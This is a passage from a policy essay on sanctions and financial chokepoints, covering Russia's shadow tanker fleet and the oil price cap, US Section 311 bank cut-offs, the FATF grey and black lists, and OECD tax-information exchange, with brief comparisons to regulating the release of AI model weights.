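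Even so, the cap affected what Western shipowners did. In March 2026 the price of Urals, Russia's main export grade, rose above the cap, and tankers with G7 links began to withdraw. Lin (2026), in *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*, put their share of Russia's crude exports that month at 20.3%, the lowest in ten months. Lin (2026) reported in August that their share had risen to its highest in a year after the price dipped in early July. Russia still exported 3.4 million barrels of crude a day in March, because other ships carried most of it.

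The coalition's members also no longer agree on the price cap. The EU and Britain lowered theirs to $44.10 in early 2026, while Japan and Canada stayed at $47.60 and the United States at $60, according to S&P Global. The EU uses a formula to recalculate its cap every six months, but in July it froze the cap at $44.10. A Greek tanker owner therefore has to follow a stricter rule than an American owner does.

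### The size of the fleet

To sell above the cap, Russia's exporters needed tankers with no Western owner or insurer. Traders and shipowners supplied them by buying old ships, often through shell companies that conceal who controls the ships. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, reports that 285 tankers carried Russian oil in October 2026. Of these, 184 belonged to the shadow fleet, and 93% of those 184 were more than 15 years old. The shadow fleet carried about two-thirds of Russia's seaborne exports of crude and refined products, or 3.6 million of 5.4 million barrels a day.

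CREA finds a similar share. It follows individual shipments and counts a tanker as part of the shadow fleet if it has no owner or insurer in a country that imposes sanctions on Russia. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) found that shadow tankers carried 63% of Russia's seaborne oil in October, and tankers with Western owners or insurers carried the remaining 37%. Ships already under sanctions carried 60%.

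Larger figures usually measure something else. Insurance Journal's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026) gives a figure of almost 1,500 tankers, including ships that carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil. CREA's own list of 590 ships covers every shadow tanker that carried Russian oil at any time in a 21-month period. France's defence minister has said that the fleet carries 80% of Russia's oil exports, well above either monthly count.

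### Sanctions on ships and pressure on registries

Governments first responded by sanctioning individual ships. By December 2026, the EU had listed 677 and Britain 655, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. A ship on the EU's list may not enter EU ports or buy services from EU companies. These bans have little effect on a tanker that loads in Russia, unloads in China and has a Russian insurer, so sanctioned ships can still carry most of the oil.

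Western governments also pressed flag states to remove sanctioned tankers from their registers, and several complied. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) reports that Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs, and that Panama has cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025. The Comoros took back control of registration from private agents and declared the papers of about 60 tankers fraudulent. Wickenden and Levi found that these ships kept claiming the Comoros flag for a median of four months before switching, most often to the Gambia or Oman. About a quarter switched directly to another false flag.

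Owners found new registers faster than governments could close the old ones. Cameroon became a favourite and then began removing tankers from its register. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea, according to KSE Institute, and 20 of them had come from Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Twelve have already changed flags again, mostly to Russia's.

Some owners claimed a flag without registering their ships. One of the most popular false flags was Malawi's, although the country is landlocked and has no ship register. Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil* counts 24 sanctioned ships that flew it while carrying Russian oil, and Malawi's transport secretary asked the International Maritime Organization to act against the "fraudsters". A false flag is cheap, but it voids the ship's insurance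 and leaves the ship without a nationality, which gives foreign navies a legal reason to board it.

### Boarding a stateless ship

Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent in a few cases, including when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The warship may send an officer to check the ship's documents and, if suspicion remains, to examine the ship further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation. Under Article 92, other states may also treat a ship as stateless if it switches between two or more flags for convenience.

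On December 1, 2026, Spanish naval personnel serving with an EU mission boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea. They photographed its registration papers, consulted further and confirmed that it had no valid flag, then let it continue. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a navy to verify a ship's nationality but does not automatically authorise seizure for breaking sanctions. On November 13, EU forces had also boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, found that its flag was false and let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026).

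Lawyers disagree about what a state may do to a stateless ship after boarding it. American courts have held that any state may exercise jurisdiction over such a ship. Others require a further ground, such as a breach of the boarding state's own law, which is easier to establish near that state's coast. Authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). They included the *Smyrtos*, which British forces seized in the English Channel in June for violating sanctions on Russia.

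On December 4, France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed in Paris to coordinate more boardings and inspections. Some also plan to make passing tankers report their insurance. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new power to seize ships and that the United States is not on the published list of supporters.

The boardings have made false flags less attractive. CREA counted 112 falsely flagged shadow tankers at the end of October 2025 and 40 a year later. It credits detentions for the decline, and the timing fits, but the registry clean-ups also changed owners' choices over the same period.

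Many owners moved to the Russian flag instead. A foreign navy has no right to board a properly registered Russian ship on the high seas just to check its nationality, and the Russian navy has begun escorting some tankers. Between October 2025 and a year later, the number of Russian-flagged tankers delivering the shadow fleet's Russian oil rose from 20 to 62, and their share of deliveries rose from 6% to 47%.

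Another 86 ships joined the Russian registry between the beginning of July and early October 2026, all of them linked to the shadow fleet, according to data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). New registrations had earlier fallen from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from a British defence think tank, interpreted that slowdown as a possible sign of limited appetite for further registrations.

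Registering a ship in Russia settles its nationality but does not make it safer. In March 2026 the Russian gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas aboard, then drifted for more than a month. CREA says Russia made no attempt to salvage the ship and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with it.

### What the measures cost Russia

The usual measure is the discount on Urals compared with Brent, the global benchmark. In the first week of November 2026, Urals sold for $31 a barrel less than Brent at Russia's Baltic ports and $33 less at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea. These were the widest gaps since April 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026). The two routes together carried about 2.3 million barrels a day, so Russian exporters received roughly $72 million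 a day less than they would have at the Brent price.

That sum overstates the cost of sanctions. Urals delivered to India's west coast was only $2.25 cheaper than Brent, so shipping, insurance and intermediaries accounted for most of the discount. Some of those costs would exist without sanctions, and freight was unusually expensive because tankers were scarce. Competition from Persian Gulf producers also weakened demand for Urals. Part of the money also stays in Russia, since Russian companies manage the ships that carry 26% of the shadow fleet's exports.

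World prices have affected Russia's income more visibly than the price cap has. Russia earned €500 million a day from fossil fuel exports in December 2025, the second-lowest figure since the invasion, according to Raghunandan, Katinas and Wickenden. In October 2026, after conflict in the Gulf had disrupted supply and raised prices, it earned €754 million a day, the most since December 2022. A price cap should reduce income most when prices are high, but Western shipowners then have to withdraw, and exporters gain most from using other ships.

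Wickenden and Levi conclude that the cap has not durably restrained Russian earnings. They argue that it worked for short periods on Urals, but that strong Chinese demand has consistently kept the price of the grade shipped from Russia's Pacific coast above the cap. They estimate that full enforcement of the existing caps on crude and products would have reduced Russia's oil export revenue in July 2026 by 17%, or about €2.2 billion, compared with no compliance at all. This estimate is based on the share of the trade that Western tankers were carrying, so the loss to Russia would be smaller if stricter enforcement drove more of those tankers away, as high prices did in March.

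The escape condition from the first section, C − c > M + pA, helps explain why exporters keep using shadow tankers. In July, Urals averaged $60.22 a barrel, about $16 above the EU cap. On a cargo of 700,000 barrels, selling at the market price instead of the cap brought in about $11.3 million more. Suppose a seizure means losing the ship and cargo, together worth $70 million (an invented figure). If KSE Institute's October count is typical, shadow tankers make at least 1,100 voyages in half a year. Thirteen detentions then imply a risk of about 1.2% per voyage and an expected loss of $0.8 million. Counting only tankers on the Baltic route, which are more exposed to European navies, raises the risk to about 3% and the expected loss to $2.2 million. The exporter also pays for older ships and worse insurance, but boardings would have to become several times more frequent before the risk of seizure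 alone made evasion unprofitable.

### When a large state can build its own substitute

Panama cleaned up its register because its customers needed European ports. Russia has its own loading ports, ship register and insurers, and it sells oil that other large countries want. China and India have ports where the tankers can unload, and neither has joined the price cap. Chinese companies manage the ships that carry 39% of the shadow fleet's exports. Buyers can also pay through banks outside the coalition, although American sanctions on banks make that harder. A checkpoint fails when a large seller and large buyers can provide their own ports, insurance and payment, and consider the trade worth the expense.

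A large shadow fleet may still not replace every Western service. In July 2026, Western-owned or Western-insured tankers carried only 34% of Russia's crude but 72% of its refined products. Arctic natural gas is even harder to move without Western companies, because year-round exports from the Yamal plant depend on 15 specialised icebreaking carriers, 14 of which are Western-owned.

The EU has chosen not to use all of that power. Greece initially blocked the EU's July 2026 sanctions package to protect Greek shipping interests. The final version lets EU companies keep carrying Russian LNG to countries outside the EU under contracts signed before the invasion. According to Wickenden and Levi, the exemption in practice benefits one company, Dynagas, which operates five of the icebreaking carriers. Russia has bought second-hand gas carriers and begun building its own. A checkpoint can therefore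 become less effective because the state that controls it is unwilling to accept the losses from using it, and the delay gives the other side time to build a substitute.

Defenders of the sanctions reply that they partly succeed if they make evasion more expensive. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market, so continued exports do not prove that it failed. In the fourth year of the war, Russia exported 6% more crude than before the invasion but earned less from oil because it had to offer discounts, according to CREA figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). EU Insider makes a similar case for boardings, which raise the cost of insuring, crewing and chartering a tanker even when the navy lets it go.

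The reply is reasonable for oil, though the high revenues of October 2026 show how easily a rise in world prices can outweigh those costs. It is weaker for model weights. Russia pays the extra cost of evasion on every cargo, so a modest penalty adds up, whereas a developer that publishes a model pays the cost of evading a release rule only once, because further downloads require no more evasion.

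## The FATF blacklist and the loss of correspondent banking

Even a bank in a country with light rules needs a bank in the United States to make payments in dollars. Governments have used this dependence to fight money laundering. The US Treasury can order American banks to stop dealing with a particular foreign bank. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, lists whole countries that fall short of them and leaves much of the punishment to banks. Some researchers want to certify countries' oversight of AI in a similar way.

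### One payment through New York

Suppose an importer in Samoa owes a South Korean manufacturer $100,000 for refrigeration parts. The importer's bank takes the equivalent in Samoan tala from the importer's account. To pay in dollars, the bank uses a correspondent account, which one bank holds at another to make payments in a currency or country it cannot reach itself. The bank sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network for banks.

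The New York bank checks the names against sanctions lists, looks for signs of laundering and deducts $100,000 from the Samoan bank's account. If the manufacturer's bank in Seoul has an account at the same New York bank, the money goes straight into it. Otherwise the New York bank sends it to the Korean bank's correspondent through Fedwire or CHIPS, the two main American systems for large payments. The bank in Seoul then credits the manufacturer. The dollars stay in the United States throughout, and only the balances that foreign banks hold there change.

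If the New York bank closes the account, the Samoan bank is still licensed and may be solvent, but it can no longer make this payment directly. It could ask a larger bank in Australia to pay through that bank's New York account, but this adds a fee and another round of checks, and the Australian bank might refuse. Imports of food and fuel, card payments and the money relatives abroad send home all depend on accounts like this.

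### Section 311

Congress gave the Treasury power over these accounts in Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed in October 2001. The Treasury can declare a foreign bank, a country, a class of transactions or a type of account to be "of primary money laundering concern." It needs reasonable grounds, but not a criminal conviction. It can then choose among five special measures. Four make American banks keep records and report information. The fifth lets the Treasury forbid American banks to hold a correspondent account for the target.

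The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) publishes its finding with a proposed rule, invites comments and may then issue a final rule. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) would apply the fifth measure to a small private bank in Zurich. American banks could not hold accounts for MBaer. They would also have to take reasonable steps to reject payments involving MBaer that arrived through another foreign bank's account, which would close the detour through Australia. These duties all fall on banks in the United States, so the US government can enforce them without Switzerland's consent.

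FinCEN's best-known target was Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau. On September 15, 2005, FinCEN accused it of helping North Korea launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars. Within days, depositors withdrew roughly a third of the bank's deposits. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in some 50 accounts linked to North Korea. The sum was small, but Treasury officials said that about two dozen other banks reduced or ended their business with North Korea. FinCEN did not issue its final rule until March 2007, eighteen months after the run.

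The measure proved hard to undo. North Korea refused to carry out a nuclear agreement until it got the $25 million back, and Washington agreed to its release. But commercial banks were afraid to handle the money, and the Bank of China declined to. In June 2007 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the funds to Russia's central bank, which sent them on to a small bank in the Russian Far East. Banco Delta Asia survived, and FinCEN repealed the rule in August 2020.

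On February 13, 2018, FinCEN accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of making money laundering a pillar of its business and of handling transactions for parties connected to North Korea's missile programme. Customers withdrew about €600 million, and the bank lost its access to dollars. Latvia's regulator blocked its payments on February 19, and the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail on February 23. Its shareholders voted to liquidate it on February 26, although FinCEN had only proposed a rule against the bank. Latvia later forbade its banks to serve certain shell companies (companies with no real business of their own), and foreign customers' share of Latvian deposits fell from about 40% at the end of 2017 to about 20% a year later.

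The role of American pressure in MBaer's closure is less clear. FINMA (2026), the Swiss financial supervisor, had opened proceedings in 2024 and found that 98% of the assets the bank had most recently taken in came from high-risk clients. In early February 2026, FINMA withdrew the bank's licence and ordered its liquidation. MBaer appealed, and a court stopped FINMA from enforcing or announcing the order. FinCEN published its proposal on February 26. The next day MBaer, which had CHF 4.9 billion in client assets at the end of 2025, dropped the appeal and went into liquidation.

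*‘Kiss of death’*, a Financial Times article published by Swissinfo, concludes that it took American pressure to close MBaer. FINMA replies that it had ordered the liquidation first. The dates suggest that FinCEN's proposed rule ended the bank's appeal, although MBaer might have lost in court anyway. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that FinCEN had still not finalized the rule by April.

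Such speed carries a risk of injustice. Some legal experts told the Financial Times that FinCEN's report on MBaer was thin and relied on blog posts and other public reporting. FINMA's investigation supports much of the case against MBaer, but a bank with no such findings against it could also fail before anyone tested the evidence. Clients suffer as well. MBaer's liquidators had begun repaying them in stages but stopped after the bank lost access to Switzerland's interbank payment system.

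FinCEN can also target specific branches of a bank. On December 2, 2026, it proposed to cut off the United Arab Emirates branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited and explicitly excluded the rest of the bank. Newsroom America's *Treasury Moves to Cut UAE Branches of Pakistan-Based Bank* (2026) reports the Treasury's estimate that those branches processed over $775 million since January 2024 for companies that may belong to Iranian laundering networks.

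The power is weaker against money that moves outside banks. Since November 17, 2025, FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) has barred American banks from holding accounts for a Cambodian conglomerate that laundered the proceeds of online fraud and North Korean hacking. Much of this business was in cryptocurrency. One Huione company ran an online marketplace that, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis, had processed at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021. The group also issued its own dollar-pegged token, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. The rule makes it harder for Huione's customers to turn their tokens into bank deposits, but they can still transfer tokens to each other without a bank.

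Downloading free model weights does not involve a bank. Section 311 does not cover AI developers as such, though other American sanctions could stop a developer from receiving dollar payments from customers abroad.

### The blacklist of 2000 to 2006

The G7 countries created the FATF in Paris in 1989, and it issued its first forty recommendations the following year. Members soon noticed that criminals could avoid stricter banks by using countries that had not joined. In 2000 the FATF adopted 25 criteria for judging outsiders, and that June it named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories". It added eight more in 2001. The 23 included the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Israel, Russia, and both Panama and the Marshall Islands, which run two of the world's largest ship registers.

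FATF members told their banks to take special care with customers from the listed places. If a government still did not act, the FATF could call for countermeasures, which it did against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru, a Pacific island with around 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 banks that had no offices there. It abolished them and left the list in 2005. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama had passed enough laws to get off the list in only a year. Myanmar was the last to leave, in October 2006.

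The campaign changed laws quickly but caused resentment. Small countries objected that a club of mostly rich states judged outsiders by rules those outsiders had not helped write and never listed its own members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted a more cooperative approach before it would assess countries against the FATF's rules, and in 2002 the FATF agreed to stop adding countries to its list. It began the present system of lists, which can also include FATF members, in 2010, after the G20 asked for one during the financial crisis.

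### How a country gets on and off the lists

The FATF has rewritten its recommendations several times, but there are still 40 of them. It recommends that governments criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Other recommendations cover freezing assets and tracking who really owns companies. The FATF has 40 members, including Russia, whose membership it has suspended. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the same rules through nine regional bodies.

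Officials from other countries check compliance in a mutual evaluation. They read the country's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question ministries, police, supervisors and banks. For each recommendation, they give the country's laws one of four grades. They also grade the country from low to high on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers. The FATF or a regional body debates the draft report before publishing it.

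Bad grades can put a country under review. In the last full round of evaluations, failing 20 of the 40 recommendations was enough, as was getting the lowest grade on six of the eleven outcomes. The country then normally had a year to improve. If it did not do enough, it agreed an action plan with the FATF and went on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. To get off the list, a country has to complete its plan, and inspectors then visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. FATF (2026) reports that Algeria and Namibia left the list in June after successful visits.

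The FATF's black list consists of "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". The FATF asks all countries to check business with these jurisdictions more closely and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures as well. The table shows the black and grey lists after the October 2026 plenary. On October 30, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, which left 18 of the 22 countries and territories in the June list, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

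| List | What the FATF asks of other countries | Who is on it |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with countermeasures | Closer checks, plus steps such as ending correspondent relationships (North Korea) or restricting new bank branches (Iran) | Iran, North Korea |
| Black, without countermeasures | Closer checks in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Grey | To take the FATF's findings into account when assessing risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

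Iran's case shows how specific the FATF's demands can be. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor Finanssivalvonta, reports that Iran has left most of its 2016 action plan undone. Iran has taken steps to ratify the UN conventions on organised crime and the financing of terrorism, but with reservations that the FATF considers far too broad. If Iran ratifies and implements both properly, the FATF will consider suspending countermeasures. In October the FATF also expressed significant concern at Vietnam's slow progress and threatened to consider next steps if it had not improved by the next meeting.

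### Why banks follow a list that binds nobody

The FATF is not backed by a treaty and cannot fine a bank or a government. Its lists have legal force only where national law refers to them. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), banks and other regulated firms in Britain must apply closer checks to customers established in a black-list country and to many transactions with people there. Until June 30, 2026, British law required the same for the grey list. The American approach is looser; FinCEN tells banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

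Banks have their own reasons to react, since penalties for breaking anti-laundering law can far exceed the income from a small foreign bank's account. American law requires banks to look for laundering in the accounts they hold for foreign banks, as FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) sets out. That order was part of a case in which the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in such penalties against Bank of America.

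Suppose, with invented figures, that a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from such an account and spends $150,000 checking the payments that pass through it, leaving a profit of $50,000. If the bank sees a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a hidden launderer will cost it $100 million in penalties, its expected annual loss is $100,000. The bank does better to close the account, even if it has no reason to think the foreign bank dishonest. Grey-listing makes closure more likely, because the New York bank will spend more on checks and probably raise its estimate of the risk.

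The lists therefore raise pA in the escape condition from the first section without any government having to catch the country doing something wrong. They also affect every bank in the country, so even banks with excellent controls have a reason to press their government to do what the FATF wants. Few shipowners have as strong an interest in how their flag state treats its other ships, though the port inspectors' ranking of flags gives them some.

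### What listing does to laws and capital

In June 2012 the Philippines, which was at risk of moving to the blacklist, enacted a law against financing terrorism in the same week that the FATF met. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tested whether such cases are part of a general pattern. She compared when listed and unlisted countries made the financing of terrorism a crime in the way the FATF requires. After allowing for differences between the countries, she found that listed ones changed their laws sooner. Morse argues that the list works mainly through the market, because banks and investors treat it as credible information about risk and governments that need foreign capital have to respond.

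The main difficulty is that the FATF does not list countries at random. When it restarted the lists, it mostly reviewed countries that had failed at least 10 of 16 especially important recommendations. Those countries had more left to fix, and many also received technical help and diplomatic pressure. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. The outcome measured is also the passage of a law, which is the easiest change for a government to make.

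Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, including a fall in foreign direct investment of about 3% of GDP. In an economy of $50 billion, the total effect would be $3.8 billion a year. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose control variables from a long list of economic and political ones.

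That is a very large effect, given that the FATF only asks other countries to take note of the list. Listing may not have caused all of it. A government that neglects its banking laws may also be in political or economic trouble that frightens investors, and the FATF began its present lists just after a worldwide financial crisis. Other studies have found smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used data on SWIFT payments and found that a grey-listed country received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2017), by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, found no consistent effect of listing on cross-border bank lending.

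Listing probably costs countries money, but the amount is uncertain, and 7.6% of GDP is best read as a high estimate. But governments have to act before economists settle the matter. A finance minister who believes the IMF figure has good reason to hurry a bill through parliament, even if the true cost is a tenth of that.

### The shell-company experiment

The FATF's own figures show a gap between having adequate laws and getting good results from them. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But while 52% had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, only 9% got good results.

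A shell company is useful to a launderer because it can open a bank account and own property while hiding the person behind it. The FATF's recommendations therefore say that whoever sets up a company should find out who owns it. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms follow this recommendation in practice, and published their results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their involvement confidential, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that form companies, in 182 countries.

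The researchers varied the emails at random. In the basic version, the customer came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In other versions, the customer claimed to be a government procurement consultant in a country known for corruption, or to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia and come from a country associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers recorded whether each firm answered and whether it asked for certified proof of identity, as the standard requires.

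In nearly half of the replies (48%), firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Mentioning the FATF's rules did not make firms noticeably more careful. Firms were less likely to answer the customer with the terrorism profile, but many of those that did answer were no stricter than usual. This is a problem for a system that relies on private firms to recognise risky customers.

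The comparison between countries is more encouraging for the FATF. The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before finding one willing to set up an untraceable company. The average was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in poorer countries and 8 in rich ones. A criminal would have found it easier to set up an anonymous company in the United States than in the Cayman Islands.

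The havens' good results are evidence against the view that all compliance exists only on paper. Several of them had been on the 2000 blacklist or feared being added to it, and they had begun to license and inspect the firms that form companies. Most American states did neither. The researchers randomised the emails but not the pressure on each country, so they could not prove that the blacklist caused the difference. Havens also depend on selling companies and bank accounts to foreigners, and they have more to lose if banks stop trusting them. The email exchanges ended before anyone formed a company, so some lax firms might have asked for documents later.

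In 2021 the US Congress passed a law that required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the requirement now applies only to certain foreign companies. The United States has never been on the FATF grey list, while the British Virgin Islands, which requires company agents to be licensed, is on it now.

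### Banks that leave whole regions

A New York bank that fears penalties can check a foreign bank more thoroughly or end the relationship. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar (2020) measured such withdrawals in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, using SWIFT data from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, which are roughly the FATF's concerns. But they also withdrew for commercial reasons, such as mergers and low profits, so the FATF's lists account for only part of the decline.

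Small countries suffer most because their accounts earn correspondent banks so little. According to the IMF, only two of Belize's nine banks still had full correspondent services by 2016, even though Belize was on neither of the FATF's lists. In the Pacific, the number of correspondent relationships fell at about twice the world average rate between 2011 and 2022. Customers who lose a bank may turn to cash couriers or unlicensed dealers, whom the police find harder to monitor, so a policy against money laundering can make some honest payments harder to trace as well as dishonest ones.

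The FATF tells countries not to cut off whole classes of customers, and to keep money flowing to families and aid groups. As Finanssivalvonta notes, it does not ask for closer checks on grey-listed countries. But its advice does not change what a bank stands to gain or lose by keeping these customers. The FATF has done more by changing which countries it reviews. Since 2024 it has given priority to its own members, to rich countries and to countries with large financial sectors, and it normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. Britain's decision to stop requiring closer checks for grey-listed countries should also help, though it weakens the threat of listing.

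### Members the FATF will not list

The FATF now sometimes lists its own members. Türkiye was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. But the FATF has never listed a G7 country or China, and Russia has been off its lists since 2002.

Russia joined the FATF in 2003, less than a year after leaving the blacklist. On February 24, 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any member. Russia cannot attend meetings or take part in decisions, but it must still follow the recommendations and pay its dues, and it remains in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia. The FATF decides by consensus, so any member that objects strongly, such as India or China, can prevent this. *Чому Росія випала з поля зору FATF* (Іванов, 2026) reports that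 the FATF kept its existing restrictions at the June 2026 meeting and added none, and partly blames Ukraine's own financial monitoring agency.

A reasonable argument for leaving Russia off the lists is that they are supposed to measure controls on illicit money, and Russia did fairly well in its 2019 evaluation. Much of the lists' influence comes from banks treating them as information about money laundering, and banks might stop doing so if the FATF listed countries for starting wars. Ukraine argues that Russia should be listed because its dealings with Iran and North Korea, both on the blacklist, and its large-scale evasion of sanctions threaten the financial system.

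Governments that disagree with the FATF can act without it. In 2022, the United States and the EU cut several large Russian banks off from dollar accounts or SWIFT. In December 2025, the European Commission added Russia to the EU's own list of high-risk countries, which requires European banks to check business with Russia more closely.

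## Bank secrecy and the automatic exchange of tax information

Money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers, but until recently Swiss banks did not share this information with foreign tax offices. Countries usually tax their residents on worldwide income, so a French saver who opened an account in Geneva still owed France the same tax, but France was unlikely to find out about the account. French banks report interest to the French tax office automatically. Because Swiss banks did not, the tax office had to rely on the saver's own declaration.

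### The list of 2000

In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 29 mostly rich countries, published *Harmful Tax Competition*. The report defined a tax haven as a place with little or no tax that also lacked transparency, refused to exchange information or attracted businesses with no real activity there. Switzerland and Luxembourg, two members with strict bank secrecy, abstained. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 havens. It left out six, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, because they had already promised reforms. Members threatened the 35 with "defensive measures", such as refusing tax deductions for payments to them.

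The political scientist Jason Sharman describes in *Havens in a Storm* (2006) how the small states escaped the OECD's pressure. They argued that the OECD was punishing outsiders for practices it tolerated in Switzerland and Luxembourg, and that it praised competition everywhere except in tax. Sharman thinks these arguments hurt the OECD because its influence rests on its reputation for impartial expertise. In May 2001 the US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for much of the project. The OECD then stopped objecting to businesses without real activity and agreed not to punish havens any sooner than members with similar practices. By April 2002 only seven places remained on its list of uncooperative havens, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The others had come off the list by making promises, and most signed no treaties for years.

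Sharman gives rhetoric much credit. The American reversal may have mattered more, though the two are hard to separate because lobbyists in Washington used the havens' arguments to win over the new administration. The OECD's list also gave banks little reason to drop customers in the listed places, unlike the money-laundering blacklist of the same year.

### Twelve treaties each

After the financial crisis, rich countries needed revenue and tried again. In April 2009 the OECD said each haven should sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging tax information, and it listed 42 havens that had not. The G20 threatened sanctions. Within five days every haven had agreed, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, count more than 300 treaties signed by the end of the year. Almost a third were between two havens, which counted toward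 the 12 for both but did not help tax offices elsewhere.

The treaties provided for exchange on request. France could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer if it already had a well-documented suspicion, but it could not ask for a list of French account holders. From 2006 to 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, or about 180 a year. In 2008 one Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered less than 1% of them each year.

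Suppose, with invented figures, that a saver evades $20,000 of tax a year and would lose $500,000 if caught. Evasion pays on average if the yearly chance of detection is under 4%. When countries exchanged tax information only on request, the chance was well below that for most savers.

Some owners of undeclared accounts responded to information-exchange agreements by moving their money. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

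Johannesen and Zucman tested whether this was typical, using confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Since some deposits belong to companies that aren't evading tax, they estimate that evaders' deposits fell by roughly twice as much.

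Little of the money returned to depositors' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Each additional treaty a country such as France signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in the havens that still had no treaty with it, which gave havens a reason to sign no more than 12.

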